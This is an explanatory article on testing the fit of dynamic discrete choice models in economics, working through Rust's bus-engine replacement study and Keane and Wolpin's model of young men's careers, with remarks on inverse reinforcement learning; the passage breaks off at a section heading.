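# How economists test the fit of dynamic discrete choice models, and what it means for inverse reinforcement learning

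## What a dynamic discrete choice model is and what can be checked

A dynamic discrete choice model describes a person who repeatedly picks one of a few actions and cares about later consequences as well as the immediate payoff. Economists use such models to infer, from a record of people's choices, what those people want and how much weight they put on the future. To do this, they assume that people maximise expected discounted utility. Utility means the immediate payoff of an action, and discounting means that a payoff next year counts for less than the same payoff today.

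The first papers of this kind came out between 1984 and 1987. *The Structural Estimation of Behavioral Models* (Keane, Todd and Wolpin, 2011) lists the decisions they studied: whether to re-enlist in the military, change occupation, renew a patent, replace a bus engine or have a child. The bus-engine paper, *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), introduced the framework that many later applications use. Machine-learning researchers work on nearly the same problem under the name inverse reinforcement learning.

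Economists usually estimate these models to predict what people will do under a policy that nobody has tried. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past data contain almost no information about how Danes would behave under a low one. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Gillingham and colleagues in 2022 estimated car owners' preferences from behaviour under the high tax, then computed what the same preferences would imply under other rates. In their calculations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol made most citizens better off, raised more revenue and reduced carbon dioxide emissions.

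This rests on an argument that the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. People's decision rules are their best responses to their circumstances, so the rules change when policy changes. A statistical summary of past behaviour therefore becomes outdated just when a government wants to use it. Preferences, according to the argument, stay the same. That last step is open to doubt. *The Limits of Inference with Theory* (Rust, 2014) broadly supports the approach, but the first limit it lists is that truly policy-invariant parameters may not exist.

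### The inference problem

A woman of 62 could retire but works another year. She may like her job, or she may dislike it and stay because her pension grows with every year she waits. Her payroll record would be the same in either case, but the forecasts would differ. If the government stopped rewarding late retirement, she would probably keep working if she likes the job and leave if she dislikes it.

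A researcher with records on thousands of workers can do better than guess by comparing workers who gain a lot from waiting with those who gain little, or healthy workers with sick ones. The model expresses these comparisons as equations.

### The equations

The state, written x, is everything the researcher observes that bears on the decision. *Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models* (Aguirregabiria and Mira, 2007) works through a retirement example in which the state includes age, health, marital status, medical spending and accumulated pension rights. The action, a, is to work or to retire. The utility u(a, x) is the current payoff of action a in state x. The transition probabilities f(x′ | a, x) are the chances of each next state x′, given the present state and action. For example, another year of work adds to pension rights, and health may worsen. The discount factor β, between 0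 and 1, is the weight on next period's payoff relative to this period's.

With only these components, the model would assign probability zero to any action other than the best one for a given state, so a single worker who chose differently would refute it. The model therefore adds a shock ε(a) to the utility of each action, which the person sees before choosing but the researcher never sees. The shock might represent a quarrel with a manager or a parent who needs care this year. Because the researcher can't see these shocks, the worker's deliberate choices look partly random.

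Most applications in the style of Rust's bus-engine paper give the shocks an extreme-value distribution, a lopsided bell curve whose main attraction is that the algebra comes out in closed form. With the spread of the shocks set to its standard value and their average to zero, the whole model is three lines:

v(a, x) = u(a, x) + β Σₓ′ f(x′ | a, x) V(x′)

V(x) = log Σₐ exp{v(a, x)}

P(a | x) = exp{v(a, x)} / Σⱼ exp{v(j, x)}

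The first line gives the value of an action before its shock is added, which is the payoff now plus β times the average value of the state the action leads to. In the second line, V(x) is the value of arriving in state x before the shocks are known. The logarithm of the sum of exponentials is a softened maximum. It is always higher than the largest single v, because a person who chooses after seeing the shocks gains from having alternatives. For example, if there are two actions and both have v = 0, then V = log 2, or about 0.69. Substituting the first line into the second gives the Bellman equation, in which V appears on both sides because the value of today's state depends on the value of tomorrow's. When β is below 1, exactly one V satisfies this equation.

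The third line is the logit formula. It converts values into choice probabilities, the probability of each action given the state that the researcher observes. These probabilities depend only on the differences in value between actions. Suppose a year of work is worth 1 unit less than a year of retirement, but leads to a future worth 2 units more, and β is 0.9. The value of working is then higher by −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8, and the formula gives a 69% chance that the worker chooses to work. As in the payroll problem, a myopic worker, with β equal to 0, would also have a 69% chance of working if a year of work were worth 0.8 units more to her than a year of retirement.

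Keane and colleagues call the dynamic model "a static model in disguise". The researcher compares the utilities of the options, as in an ordinary logit model of a one-off choice, but adds to each utility the expected value of what follows from that choice. All the extra work is in computing that expected value.

### What the researcher assumes

Several of the standard assumptions are made for convenience, and Aguirregabiria and Mira openly discuss their drawbacks. The shocks are independent over time and between people. Given the current state and action, they also have no effect on next period's state. If a shock in the retirement example is a bout of illness, it can push someone out of work this year but cannot make her sicker next year, unless the illness shows up in the recorded health variable. The shocks to different actions are also independent, which is hard to defend when the actions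 are two kinds of job and the shock is bad health, because bad health would probably affect both.

Independence over time is the assumption researchers relax most often, because people differ in lasting ways that surveys don't record. Someone who stays in office work for ten years may find it hard to switch occupations, or may be good at office work. A model that leaves out differences in ability will overestimate how hard it is to switch. To account for such differences, researchers commonly assume that the population consists of a few unobserved types with different abilities or tastes. They solve the model once for each type and estimate each type's share along with the other parameters.

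The model must also specify what people expect. Researchers usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual transition probabilities. If one in ten healthy 62-year-olds falls ill within the year, healthy 62-year-olds are assumed to know it. Aguirregabiria and Mira point out that without an assumption about beliefs, a researcher who has data only on choices and states cannot in general separate what people want from what they believe. Where surveys have asked people about their expectations, researchers can use the answers to separate the two.

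Most researchers fix the discount factor β in advance instead of estimating it, because choice data usually provide little information about it. They also assume β is constant over time, which rules out people who discount heavily between this year and next but only slightly between later years.

### Estimation

The likelihood of a model is the probability it gives to the choices that people in the data actually made. Maximum likelihood estimation looks for the parameter values that make this probability as large as possible. For computation researchers use its logarithm, which turns a long product into a sum. Leaving aside the unobserved types, the part that concerns choices is

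log L(θ) = Σᵢ Σₜ log P(aᵢₜ | xᵢₜ, θ)

where i runs over people, t over periods, and θ stands for the unknown parameters of the utility function. The transition probabilities usually come first and separately, since counting how often people's health worsens requires no theory of choice.

To search for θ, the researcher starts with a trial value and solves the person's problem as if that value described her true preferences. If the model has a last period, the researcher works backwards from the oldest age. Otherwise, she starts with a guess for V and applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until V stops changing. The solution gives choice probabilities, which are used to compute the likelihood. The researcher then adjusts θ in the direction that raises the likelihood, solves the problem again, and continues until no adjustment helps. Rust named this the nested fixed point algorithm because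 the solution of one problem sits inside the search for the other. The likelihood can have several peaks, so a careful researcher also checks that the search has not stopped at a lower one.

Solving the problem hundreds of times is expensive when there are many states. In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid it, by running the logit formula in reverse:

log[P(a | x) / P(a′ | x)] = v(a, x) − v(a′, x)

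If 69% of workers in some state keep working and 31% retire, the difference in value between working and retiring must be log(0.69/0.31), or 0.8. The first of the two steps is therefore to record how often people choose each action in each state, and how states change. In the second step, the researcher computes the expected stream of future payoffs for someone who keeps choosing with those frequencies, with a correction for the shocks, and then looks for the utility parameters that best explain current choices. When utility is a weighted sum of known variables, the researcher needs to compute the future streams only once, and the remaining estimation is close to an ordinary logit regression.

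The first step is a problem when there are many states and few people, because some of the frequencies will rest on a handful of observations, and the noise carries over into the estimated utilities. Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira later proposed repeating the two steps, each time replacing the raw frequencies with the choice probabilities that the latest estimates imply. Rawat and Rust note that if the repetitions converge, they give the same estimates as the full search over the choice likelihood.

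### Comparing a model with data

Economists don't observe utilities or discount factors, so they have to check the model against behaviour. The simplest check compares observed choice frequencies, such as the share of people who work at each age or in each state, with those the estimated model predicts.

Choice frequencies by age don't show whether individuals keep making the same choice. Suppose half of a group works in offices at age 30, and half does at age 31. They could be the same people, or everyone could have switched. Transition rates, such as the share of this year's office workers who were also office workers last year, distinguish the two cases. Matching them is a harder test because the model has to reproduce persistence as well as averages.

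The likelihood condenses all the choices into one number, which is hard to interpret without a benchmark. One benchmark is the saturated model, which has a free choice probability for every observed state. Its fitted probabilities equal the observed choice frequencies, so no model in which choices depend only on the observed state can have a higher likelihood. The gap between a dynamic model's likelihood and the saturated model's measures how much the dynamic model's theory of behaviour fails to capture.

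A likelihood ratio test checks whether a shortfall is larger than chance would produce. It compares a model with a restricted version of the same model, and its statistic is twice the difference between their log-likelihoods. If the restriction is true, then in large samples the statistic follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom for each restriction. For example, if removing health from the utility function lowers the log-likelihood from −997 to −1,000, the statistic is 6. With one restriction, chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only one time in twenty, so the researcher rejects the model without health. The model with health fits better, but it may still fit poorly. A test against the saturated model is more demanding. With 50 states, two actions and four estimated parameters, the dynamic model imposes 46 restrictions, and the test covers all of them jointly.

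The chi-square goodness-of-fit test compares observed counts with predicted ones. For each cell of a table, the researcher squares the difference and divides by the predicted count, then adds up the results. If a model predicts that 69 of 100 workers stay on and only 60 do, the sum is 81/69 + 81/31, or about 3.8, just below the 3.84 needed to reject the model with one degree of freedom. (Estimating the model on the same data changes the degrees of freedom.) With 1,000 workers and the same percentages, the sum is about 38 and the test firmly rejects the model, although the prediction is off by nine percentage points in both cases. A model may therefore pass only because the sample is small, or fail because of an error too small to matter for the question at hand.

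Keane and colleagues report that formal tests generally reject dynamic discrete choice models, even ones with hundreds of parameters. They do not think this disqualifies the models, since with enough data a test would reject any simplification of human behaviour. They prefer to ask which model predicts best for a given purpose. They raise a more damaging objection to the tests that models pass, which is that researchers look at where a model misses the data, add a parameter or change a functional form, and estimate again. After several rounds, the model has been adjusted to fit the data it is tested on, so the standard tests, which assume the researcher specified the model beforehand, no longer apply.

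### Fit, holdouts and new policies

All of this concerns within-sample fit, the agreement between a model and the data used to estimate it. A stricter check is to hold out some of the data, such as a random tenth of the workers, and test the model's predictions on it. This will expose a model that has fitted chance patterns in the sample. But the held-out workers face the same pension rules as everyone else, so a model with the wrong account of why people work can still predict their behavior well.

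A counterfactual prediction concerns behaviour under rules or conditions absent from the estimation data, as in the Danish tax exercise. Keane and colleagues give the example of a childcare subsidy where every family has always paid the same price for childcare. Because the price has never varied, economists can't estimate its effect directly from the data, and the forecast has to come from the model's account of how families weigh money against time at home. A good fit under the old price is limited evidence that the forecast is right, because models with different utilities can imply identical choices until the rules change.

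Researchers cannot test most counterfactual predictions, because governments do not adopt most policies. But sometimes the rules change, or differ from place to place, or an experimenter changes them for a randomly chosen group. A researcher can then estimate the model on people under one set of rules and check its predictions against the behaviour of people under the other, who form a nonrandom holdout sample. In an early example, which used a static choice model, Daniel McFadden and Antti Talvitie estimated how travellers chose between existing modes of transport before the Bay Area Rapid Transit system opened around San Francisco. They forecast how many would take the new trains and, after the system opened, compared the forecast with actual use.

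Such tests are much scarcer than reports of within-sample fit. In 2014, nearly four decades after Lucas's argument, Rust thought it was still unclear whether structural models, which estimate preferences and beliefs, had made policy forecasts significantly more accurate. He could point to few clear cases in which they had measurably improved an actual policy.

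## Bus engines: a fit test that accepted both a patient and a myopic manager

Harold Zurcher ran maintenance at the Madison Metropolitan Bus Company in Wisconsin. Each month he decided, for each bus, whether to keep the engine or replace it with one rebuilt in the company's machine shop. A worn engine cost more to run and could strand passengers, but a replacement cost between about $7,500 and $9,500 at 1985 prices. Rust built his bus-engine paper around Zurcher's replacement decisions partly because they gave the theory a fair chance. Zurcher had more than twenty years' experience, his job gave him a reason to choose well, and he had faced the same problem many times.

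Zurcher supplied monthly odometer readings and a repair diary for 162 buses, covering December 1974 to May 1985. Rust estimated the model on the 104 newest buses, which gave 8,156 bus-months. Zurcher replaced an engine in only 60 of those months, with 27 replacements in a batch of GMC buses from 1979 and 33 in a batch from 1975. Rust fitted the model to the 37 buses from 1975, then to the 67 newer ones, and then to all 104 together.

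The state x is the mileage since the last replacement, sorted into 90 bins of 5,000 miles. Keeping the engine has utility −c(x) and replacing it has utility −RC, where RC is the cost of a replacement and c(x) is how much more an engine with mileage x costs to run each month than a new one. Running costs include fuel, repairs, and whatever Zurcher thought a breakdown cost the company in goodwill. Rust had no records of these costs, so he had to infer c(x) from when Zurcher replaced engines. In the simplest version, costs rise linearly with mileage, c(x) = θx, and Rust had to estimate only RC and θ from the choices.

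A monthly shock might be a failed component or a shop with no free service bay. Without these shocks, the best policy would be to replace every engine at the same mileage, but the replacements in the sample ranged from 121,300 to 387,300 miles.

Rust solved the model for two values of the monthly discount factor β. At .9999, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 0.1% a year, Zurcher is patient and treats a new engine as an investment. At 0, he is myopic and replaces an engine only when this month's running cost exceeds the cost of replacement, after allowing for the month's shocks.

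### Both managers pass

If c(x) can take any value in each bin, the model becomes the saturated model, whose log-likelihood for all 104 buses is −261.641. With straight-line costs, the log-likelihood is −300.250 for the patient manager and −306.641 for the myopic one. Twice the gap to the saturated model is 77.2 for the patient manager and 90.0 for the myopic one.

The saturated model has 90 free probabilities, and the patient and myopic models have two parameters each, which leaves 88 restrictions to test. With 88 degrees of freedom, the statistic for a true model exceeds 110.9 one time in twenty. Both models' statistics are well below that. If the patient model were true, a statistic at least as large as its 77.2 would occur about 79% of the time. The corresponding figure for the myopic model is 42%. A researcher who had estimated only the myopic model could have reported that it passed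 a specification test on more than 8,000 observations.

The test is weak because it checks for every kind of misfit at once. With 88 degrees of freedom, its statistic has a standard deviation of about 13, so the 12.8 difference between the two managers' statistics is about as large as ordinary noise. The same difference would be decisive in a test for myopia alone.

The data are also sparse for a test with this many cells. No engine went past 387,300 miles, so at least 12 of the 90 bins are empty and at most 76 restrictions can be tested. Both managers still pass with 76 restrictions, where the threshold is 97.4. The 60 replacements span 54 bins, or about one per bin, but a common rule of thumb is an expected count of at least five in each cell. Cells with expected counts far below one usually add less to the statistic than they would under the chi-square distribution, which makes the test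 more lenient than its nominal 5% level.

The test can still reject a model that fits badly enough. Rust also tried a hyperbolic cost function, in which costs rise steeply near the top of the mileage range. With that function, the test rejects the myopic model, whose statistic of 128 is above the threshold, but accepts the patient one, whose statistic is 88.

### Testing for myopia directly

Rust also tested the myopic manager against the patient one. Fixing β at 0 is a single restriction, so the test rejects myopia at the 5% level when the statistic exceeds 3.84. With straight-line costs, the statistic is 4.76 for the newer buses, 3.75 for the 1975 buses and 12.78 for the pooled sample. If Zurcher was myopic, the chance of a statistic at least this large (the p-value) is 0.029 for the newer buses and 0.053 for the 1975 buses. Rust printed 0.0035 for the pooled sample, but a statistic of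 12.78 corresponds to 0.00035. When he repeated the test with 175 mileage bins, he got a statistic of 12.70 and printed 0.00037, so the first figure is almost certainly missing a zero.

Strictly, the calculation should use the best-fitting β instead of .9999. This makes little difference, since Rust found that changing β to .98 or .999999 hardly changed the likelihood.

Rust concluded that the data clearly reject myopia. Most of the support for "clearly" comes from the pooled sample, which deserves the least trust because it forces old and new buses to share one replacement cost and one cost slope. A test of that restriction, using the patient model's choice likelihoods, rejects it with a p-value of 0.014. (Rust's own test of pooling also includes differences in monthly mileage, and rejects pooling far more strongly.) If each set of buses has its own replacement cost and cost slope, the two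 separate test statistics against a myopic Zurcher sum to 8.5, with a p-value of about 0.004, which is still fairly strong evidence. But for the 1975 buses alone, on which Rust based his graphs and forecasts, the test narrowly fails to reject myopia at the usual 5% level.

Because the result for the 1975 buses is so close to the rejection threshold, small errors in the data could matter. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, rebuilt the mileage bins from the raw records and got a statistic of 3.10 for these buses, which raised the p-value from 0.053 to 0.078. Ferrall dropped that figure in the final version of the paper (2023), which used another team's code that reproduces the original data exactly, and traced the discrepancy to a rounding error. The original program rounded mileage up to the next bin when it should have rounded down. In most months this is harmless,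 because the old and new readings both shift by one bin. After a replacement, however, the program counted a bin that the bus had not travelled.

Correcting the error reclassified 33 observations for the 1975 buses, the same as the number of replacements. The p-values changed only slightly, to 0.052 for the 1975 buses and 0.0003 for the pooled sample. Ferrall also solved the model independently, and the replacement probabilities matched those in the original graph. The 1987 computation therefore stands, but its interpretation remains open.

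### The gap closes when costs can bend

All of these tests of myopia assume that running costs rise linearly. Rust also estimated the model with several other cost functions, and the log-likelihoods for the pooled sample show how much the test results depend on that assumption.

| Cost function | Cost parameters | Patient (β = .9999) | Myopic (β = 0) | Twice the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
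| Hyperbolic | 1 | −305.605 | −325.700 | 40.2 |
| Linear | 1 | −300.250 | −306.641 | 12.8 |
| Square root | 1 | −299.314 | −302.703 | 6.8 |
| Hyperbolic plus square root | 2 | −298.866 | −301.064 | 4.4 |
| Quadratic | 2 | −297.939 | −299.328 | 2.8 |
| Cubic | 3 | −296.515 | −296.411 | −0.2 |
| Any function (saturated) | one per bin | −261.641 | −261.641 | 0 |

With a quadratic cost function the patient manager's lead is no longer significant, and with a cubic the myopic manager is very slightly ahead.

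The logit formula explains why. Let P(x) be the probability that Zurcher replaces an engine with mileage x. Then

log[P(x) / (1 − P(x))] = c(x) − RC + βG(x)

where G(x) is the future benefit of starting next month with a new engine instead of one with mileage x. For a myopic manager the last term is zero. If his costs rise in a straight line, the log-odds of replacement must do so too. With Rust's estimates for the 1975 buses, the myopic manager's monthly chance of replacing an engine roughly doubles with every 50,000 miles.

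For a patient manager, by contrast, G(x) levels off. He can always buy a new engine next month, so keeping an old one today can't cost him much more than the price of a replacement. His chance of replacing an engine therefore rises and then flattens, even if running costs keep climbing. The two straight-line models have the same number of free parameters, so the 12.8-point difference between them comes entirely from the shapes of these two curves. With a cubic cost function, the myopic manager's curve can bend too, and the myopic model then fits no worse than the patient one. The direct test rejects only the combination of myopia and straight-line costs.

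For the 1975 buses, the patient model comes within 0.6 log-likelihood points of the myopic cubic model while using one cost parameter instead of three. That simplicity is a reasonable argument for the patient model if there is some reason to expect costs to be roughly linear. The replacement records contain no costs, so that reason has to come from somewhere else.

Rust ran into the same problem when he tried to estimate β. Raising RC or lowering β makes Zurcher postpone replacements, so a patient manager with expensive engines looks almost the same in the data as a less patient one with cheaper engines. For the 1975 buses, the estimate of RC is 10.1 when β is .9999 and 7.6 when β is 0 (both in units of the shocks). When Rust left β free, the search algorithm had difficulty and tended to push β towards 1. He suggested that this might be rounding error, or that Zurcher might have been minimising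 long-run average costs, which is the limit of the discounted problem as β approaches 1. In a footnote he acknowledged that, in general, a researcher cannot infer β from choices without already knowing something about the form of the utility function.

### What the estimates mean in dollars

The case against a myopic Zurcher looks much stronger when the estimates are converted to dollars. Rust knew the actual cost of a replacement from the company, so he could divide it by the estimated RC to find how many dollars one unit of utility was worth.

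He first used this to explain why Zurcher replaced engines on the newer buses 57,600 miles earlier on average than on the 1975 buses, even though each replacement cost about 25% more. According to the patient model, monthly running costs rise by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the newer buses but by only $1.70 on the 1975 buses, so it makes sense to replace the newer buses' engines sooner.

For the 1975 buses, the same conversion for the myopic model (β = 0) implies that monthly running costs rise by about $70 for every 5,000 miles, some forty times as fast as in the patient model. An engine with 300,000 miles on it would cost about $4,200 a month more to run than a new one, compared with about $100 in the patient model. The myopic manager would therefore be keeping engines whose extra running costs matched the $7,513 price of a replacement about every two months. The estimated costs have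 to be this high because he ignores what a new engine would save in later months, so only an enormous saving this month can explain why he ever replaces one.

Rust called such costs implausible and took this as the reason to believe β is large. Zurcher told him that maintenance costs rise very slowly with mileage. I find the likelihoods much weaker evidence for a large β.

This evidence comes from outside the choice data: a price list, and a conversation with the man who made the decisions.

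### Zurcher picks a curve

The two managers differ most in how they treat old engines. This shows in the hazard rate, the chance that Zurcher replaces an engine this month given that it has lasted to its present mileage. For the 1975 buses with straight-line costs, the patient model's hazard rises gently and flattens out at about 7% by 450,000 miles, where the myopic model's hazard is above 20% and climbing fast.

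Few buses in the sample went past 300,000 miles, so the observed replacements can't be used to tell which curve is right. Above that mileage, the observed rate in a bin can be 0 or 1 depending on whether a single bus got a new engine, and the estimated curves mostly reflect the choice of cost function. With cubic costs the hazard rises sharply after 300,000 miles, and with quadratic costs it falls after 350,000. Rust found no significant difference in likelihood between the two cost functions.

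Rust chose between the models on other grounds. He believed that the hazard should never fall as mileage rises, which ruled out the quadratic. He then asked Zurcher which curves best described his own behaviour, and Zurcher picked those from the linear and square-root models, which flatten out at 7 or 8% after 350,000 miles. Rust thought this made mechanical sense because the garage replaced parts as they failed, so an engine with 400,000 miles would contain many newer components and was unlikely to fall apart suddenly.

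Economists can rarely ask the person in their data to choose among the fitted models, and Zurcher's answer is useful at mileages where the records contain little evidence. But he was choosing among replacement curves, and a replacement curve doesn't determine a discount factor. A myopic manager with running costs c(x) = RC + log[P(x) / (1 − P(x))] would produce any curve P(x) exactly. Zurcher's choice counts against the myopic model with linear costs, but his remark that costs rise slowly is better evidence against myopia in general.

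### Shocks that persist

The model assumes that, given the mileage, one month's shocks are independent of the next month's. Rust tested this by adding last month's decision to the formula for this month's choice. If the assumption holds, the added term should make no difference.

The patient model passes on the 1975 buses, with a statistic of 2.05 and a p-value of 0.15. It fails on the newer buses (8.15, p = 0.004) and on the pooled sample (21.4, p below 0.00001). The myopic model fails in all three samples, with statistics of 27, 33 and 60. The gap between the two models is much wider on this test than in the likelihoods, but Rust ran the test only with straight-line costs, where the myopic model is already at a disadvantage.

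Rust suspected that the failures came from lasting differences between buses. A bus with a troublesome engine or a hard route will have high unrecorded costs month after month. The model also assumes that each month's mileage is independent of the last, but in the raw odometer data a bus that ran far in one month tended to run far in the next. After Rust sorted the data into 5,000-mile bins, this pattern was no longer significant at the 1% level, and he used the binned data.

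Aguirregabiria, Gu and Luo (2018), in *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models*, returned to the question with a method that lets each bus have its own permanent replacement and maintenance costs. The method can use only buses with at least one replacement, which left 59 of the 104. They measured engine age in years instead of miles, and estimated that maintenance costs rise by 1.70 in the last year before they level off, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 in models that treat all buses as alike. But the estimate had a standard error of 1.02, and their test could not reject the hypothesis that the buses were alike (p between 0.19 and 0.22).

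Their simulations suggest that this result offers little reassurance. In simulated fleets of 1,000 buses with varying replacement costs, a model that ignored the variation underestimated the cost slope by around 40%. The test detected the problem in 78% of samples covering seven periods and in every sample covering fourteen. With 59 buses, the test could easily miss a bias of this size.

### Engine life and the demand for engines

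Rust also compared the model with the average mileage at which engines were replaced. For the 1975 buses, the patient model predicts that engines last 287,892 miles in the long run. The 33 engines that Zurcher replaced had averaged 257,336 miles. Rust pointed out that the gap is less than half a standard deviation.

That comparison is lenient, because the standard deviation of 65,477 miles describes how much individual engines vary. The average over 33 engines has a standard error of only about 11,400 miles, so the prediction is 2.7 standard errors too high. Part of the gap arises because the records stop in May 1985, when five of the 37 buses still had their first engines, at an average of 337,000 miles. The observed average leaves these engines out. Including them at that mileage raises it to about 268,000 miles, and it would be higher still if they had been followed until replacement.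 The model may still overstate how long engines last, but by less than the raw gap.

An average of this kind would not separate the two managers anyway. At the actual price of an engine, the patient and myopic models predict the same number of replacements a year, and therefore about the same average engine life. Their predictions differ only when the price changes.

Finally, Rust computed how many engines the garage would buy each year at other prices. The demand curves of the patient and myopic models cross at $4,343, the actual cost of parts for the 1975 buses. At lower prices the myopic model predicts more replacements than the patient one, and at higher prices it predicts fewer. If engines become permanently more expensive, a patient manager knows that next year's replacement will cost more too, so he gains less by waiting. A myopic manager compares the new price only with this month's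 running costs, so he reacts more strongly.

Engine prices hardly moved during the ten years of records. Rust observed that all the data would therefore sit in a small cluster around the point where the curves cross, and that many different demand curves would fit them equally well. He meant this as an argument for a structural model and against estimating demand directly from past prices, but it also applies to his own two models. They predict different demand for engines after a price rise, and the past replacements give a garage manager deciding how many to stock little basis for choosing between them.

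None of these checks used choices that Rust had held out of estimation. He left out 58 older buses, but they would have made an awkward test. The company had moved older buses to charter work and quiet routes, which is a way of dealing with worn engines that the model leaves out because it takes each bus's mileage as given.

### Other preferences that fit the same buses

Later researchers have relaxed other assumptions and also found that different parameter values can fit the same data. In 2013 Norets and Tang worked out which cost parameters remain possible in a model like Rust's when the shocks' distribution is unknown instead of assumed to be logistic. *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) recovers the same set of values by a different method. Its calculation starts from the exact replacement probabilities, as if the fleet were infinitely large,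 and still produces a set of possible values instead of a single pair.

Lu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Did Harold Zurcher Have Time-Separable Preferences?*, changed the preferences themselves. In the standard model, a person who can do nothing about an uncertain outcome does not care when he learns it. Lu and colleagues allowed Zurcher to care about this, to dislike risk, and to value the fares a bus brings in. They fitted four models to the bus data, ranging from Rust's original preferences to the most flexible version.

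The log-likelihoods range from −301.63 for the original preferences to −299.44 for the most flexible, a difference of about two points for three extra parameters. The test of standard preferences against the flexible kind has a p-value of 0.097, which Lu and colleagues count as a rejection at the 10% level. Although the models fit the data almost equally well, the estimated rise in maintenance costs with mileage is about five times as large in the most flexible model as in the original one, with the replacement cost fixed at the same value in both.

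Lu and colleagues also treated β as known, fixing it at .9 a month, and did not test that value. At .9, a payoff a year away counts for only 28% as much as one today. Rust's patient manager would give it almost full weight.

They then asked what guaranteed monthly payment Zurcher would accept in place of revenue that varies with mileage. The model with standard preferences and risk aversion and the flexible model give answers that differ by a factor of two, $120 and $61.60. (The paper's introduction attributes the higher figure to the flexible model, but its results section attributes it to the standard one.) A transit authority designing such a subsidy would need to know which model is right, and the 1.4-point difference in their log-likelihoods is weak evidence for either.

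## Young men's careers: comparing predicted and observed choices age by age

Rust studied a single decision-maker and had to infer his costs. Labour economists more often have a few years of records on each of many people, including one of the payoffs, the wage. In *The Career Decisions of Young Men*, Keane and Wolpin (1997) used such records to test whether a theory of investment in skills could reproduce how young American men move between school, work and home. They checked the model mainly by comparing predicted and observed choices at each age, and reported the failures of their first version as well as the success of their second.

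### The men and the model

The data come from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979, which interviewed the same people repeatedly. For each year from age 16, Keane and Wolpin assigned each of 1,373 white men to one of five options: school, white-collar work, blue-collar work, the military or home. Home is a residual category that includes men who enrolled in school but didn't complete the grade, and men who worked too few weeks or hours to count as employed. The sample has 12,359 yearly observations but only 256 men at age 26, partly because the records stop in 1987, before the younger men had reached that age.

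In the model, a man chooses among the five options every year until he is 65. The reward for a job is the wage, which depends on his schooling, his experience in each occupation and the skills he had at 16. School requires effort and, after grade 12, tuition. The researchers must infer the value of staying home. Because the data include wages, all of these rewards are measured in dollars.

The yearly shocks follow a normal distribution instead of the extreme-value distribution in Rust's model, and shocks to different occupations can be correlated. The choice probabilities then have no simple formula, so Keane and Wolpin approximated them by simulation, working backwards from age 65. They also assumed that each man knows every price and reward function and is unsure only about future shocks. Heckman (2021), in lecture slides on *The Career Decisions of Young Men*, calls this a strong assumption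 and lists later work that relaxes it.

### Four hidden types

To allow for lasting differences that the survey doesn't measure, Keane and Wolpin assumed four unobserved types of men, with different starting skills and tastes. The probability of a man's recorded history is a weighted average over the types:

P(history | g) = Σₖ πₖ(g) Πₐ P(choice and wage at age a | state, type k)

Here g is his schooling at age 16, and πₖ(g) is the share of type k among men with that much schooling. The shares depend only on whether a man had finished grade 10 by age 16.

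Types help the model fit because they produce persistence. Suppose half of all men choose white-collar work with probability 0.9 every year and the other half with probability 0.1. The overall share choosing white-collar work is 50% each year, as it would be if everyone tossed a coin. But 82% of the men in white-collar work this year will choose it again next year, because most of them belong to the first group.

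In the first version of the model, types account for 18 of the 50 parameters. Twelve describe how the types differ in the two civilian occupations, in school and at home, and six describe their shares. Theory doesn't determine how many types there should be, and researchers usually add them until the model fits well. *Structural models for policy-making* (Eisenhauer, Gabler and colleagues, 2021) describes how much these early differences matter as the most important finding of the 1997 paper. Nobody observed the types directly, and they stand for whatever lasting differences the rest of the model fails to explain.

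### From 5,000 simulated careers to a chi-square

Keane and Wolpin simulated 5,000 careers from the estimated model. Each simulated man has a type and a starting level of schooling. He draws a set of shocks at 16, takes the option with the highest value, and enters the next year with his schooling and experience updated. The share of simulated men in each option at each age is the model's prediction. Keane and Wolpin compared these shares with those in the survey using a chi-square statistic.

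For example, 1,178 of the 1,373 men (85.8%) were in school at 16. The basic model predicts 63.9%, or about 877. The difference is 301, so this cell adds 301² / 877, or about 103, to the chi-square statistic.

The published statistic for age 16 is 213.2, which is too small to cover all five options. The model puts 496 men in the four options other than school, but the survey found only 195 there. However the model divides those men up, the four options add at least 182 to the statistic, and including school would bring the total to at least 285. Keane and Wolpin marked cells with fewer than five observations, and very few 16-year-olds were in white-collar jobs or the military, so the published total probably leaves those cells out. Even the published figure shows a very poor fit. With four degrees of freedom, a true model would produce a statistic above 9.5 only one time in twenty.

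### How the basic model fails

Keane and Wolpin found that the basic model's predicted shares differed significantly from the data at nearly every age, with a few exceptions for white- and blue-collar work. The theory had looked promising before estimation because it implies that school attendance falls with age, employment and wages rise, and men tend to stay in the same occupation, all of which appear in the survey.

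It also made men switch too often. The table gives the percentage of men in each option who chose it again the following year.

| Option | Survey | Basic model |
|---|---|---|
| School | 69.9 | 54.9 |
| Home | 47.2 | 24.0 |
| White-collar work | 67.4 | 45.9 |
| Blue-collar work | 73.4 | 67.3 |
| Military | 80.5 | 47.6 |

The four types therefore produced far too little persistence, partly because the model understated the effect of a first year in an occupation. In the survey, a first year of white-collar work raised the chance of choosing it again by 31 percentage points, compared with only 15 in the model. For blue-collar work, the increase was 37 points in the survey and 27 in the model.

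The predicted averages and spreads of wages were close to the data between ages 16 and 26, but the wage forecasts for later ages were implausibly high. The basic model predicts white-collar wages of $400,401 at age 60, in 1987 dollars, about twelve times the average white-collar wage of the men in the sample at 26.

The estimated wage equation explains why. With x years of white-collar experience, the logarithm of the wage is higher by 0.117x − 0.000461x². The second term is meant to make the curve flatten and eventually turn down, as wages do late in real careers, but with these estimates the curve peaks only after 127 years. Ten years of experience multiply the wage by about 3, which is believable for a young man, but forty years multiply it by about 50. Nobody in the sample had more than ten years of experience, so the data did little to constrain the curve beyond that point.

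The estimated discount factor β was also strangely low, at .78 a year. At that rate, a payoff ten years away counts for only 8% as much as the same payoff today, which is hard to reconcile with the number of young men who pay for college. The estimate may have been low because the model forecast a fiftyfold rise in white-collar wages, and patient men who expected such a rise would hardly ever choose anything else.

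### Thirty-three more parameters

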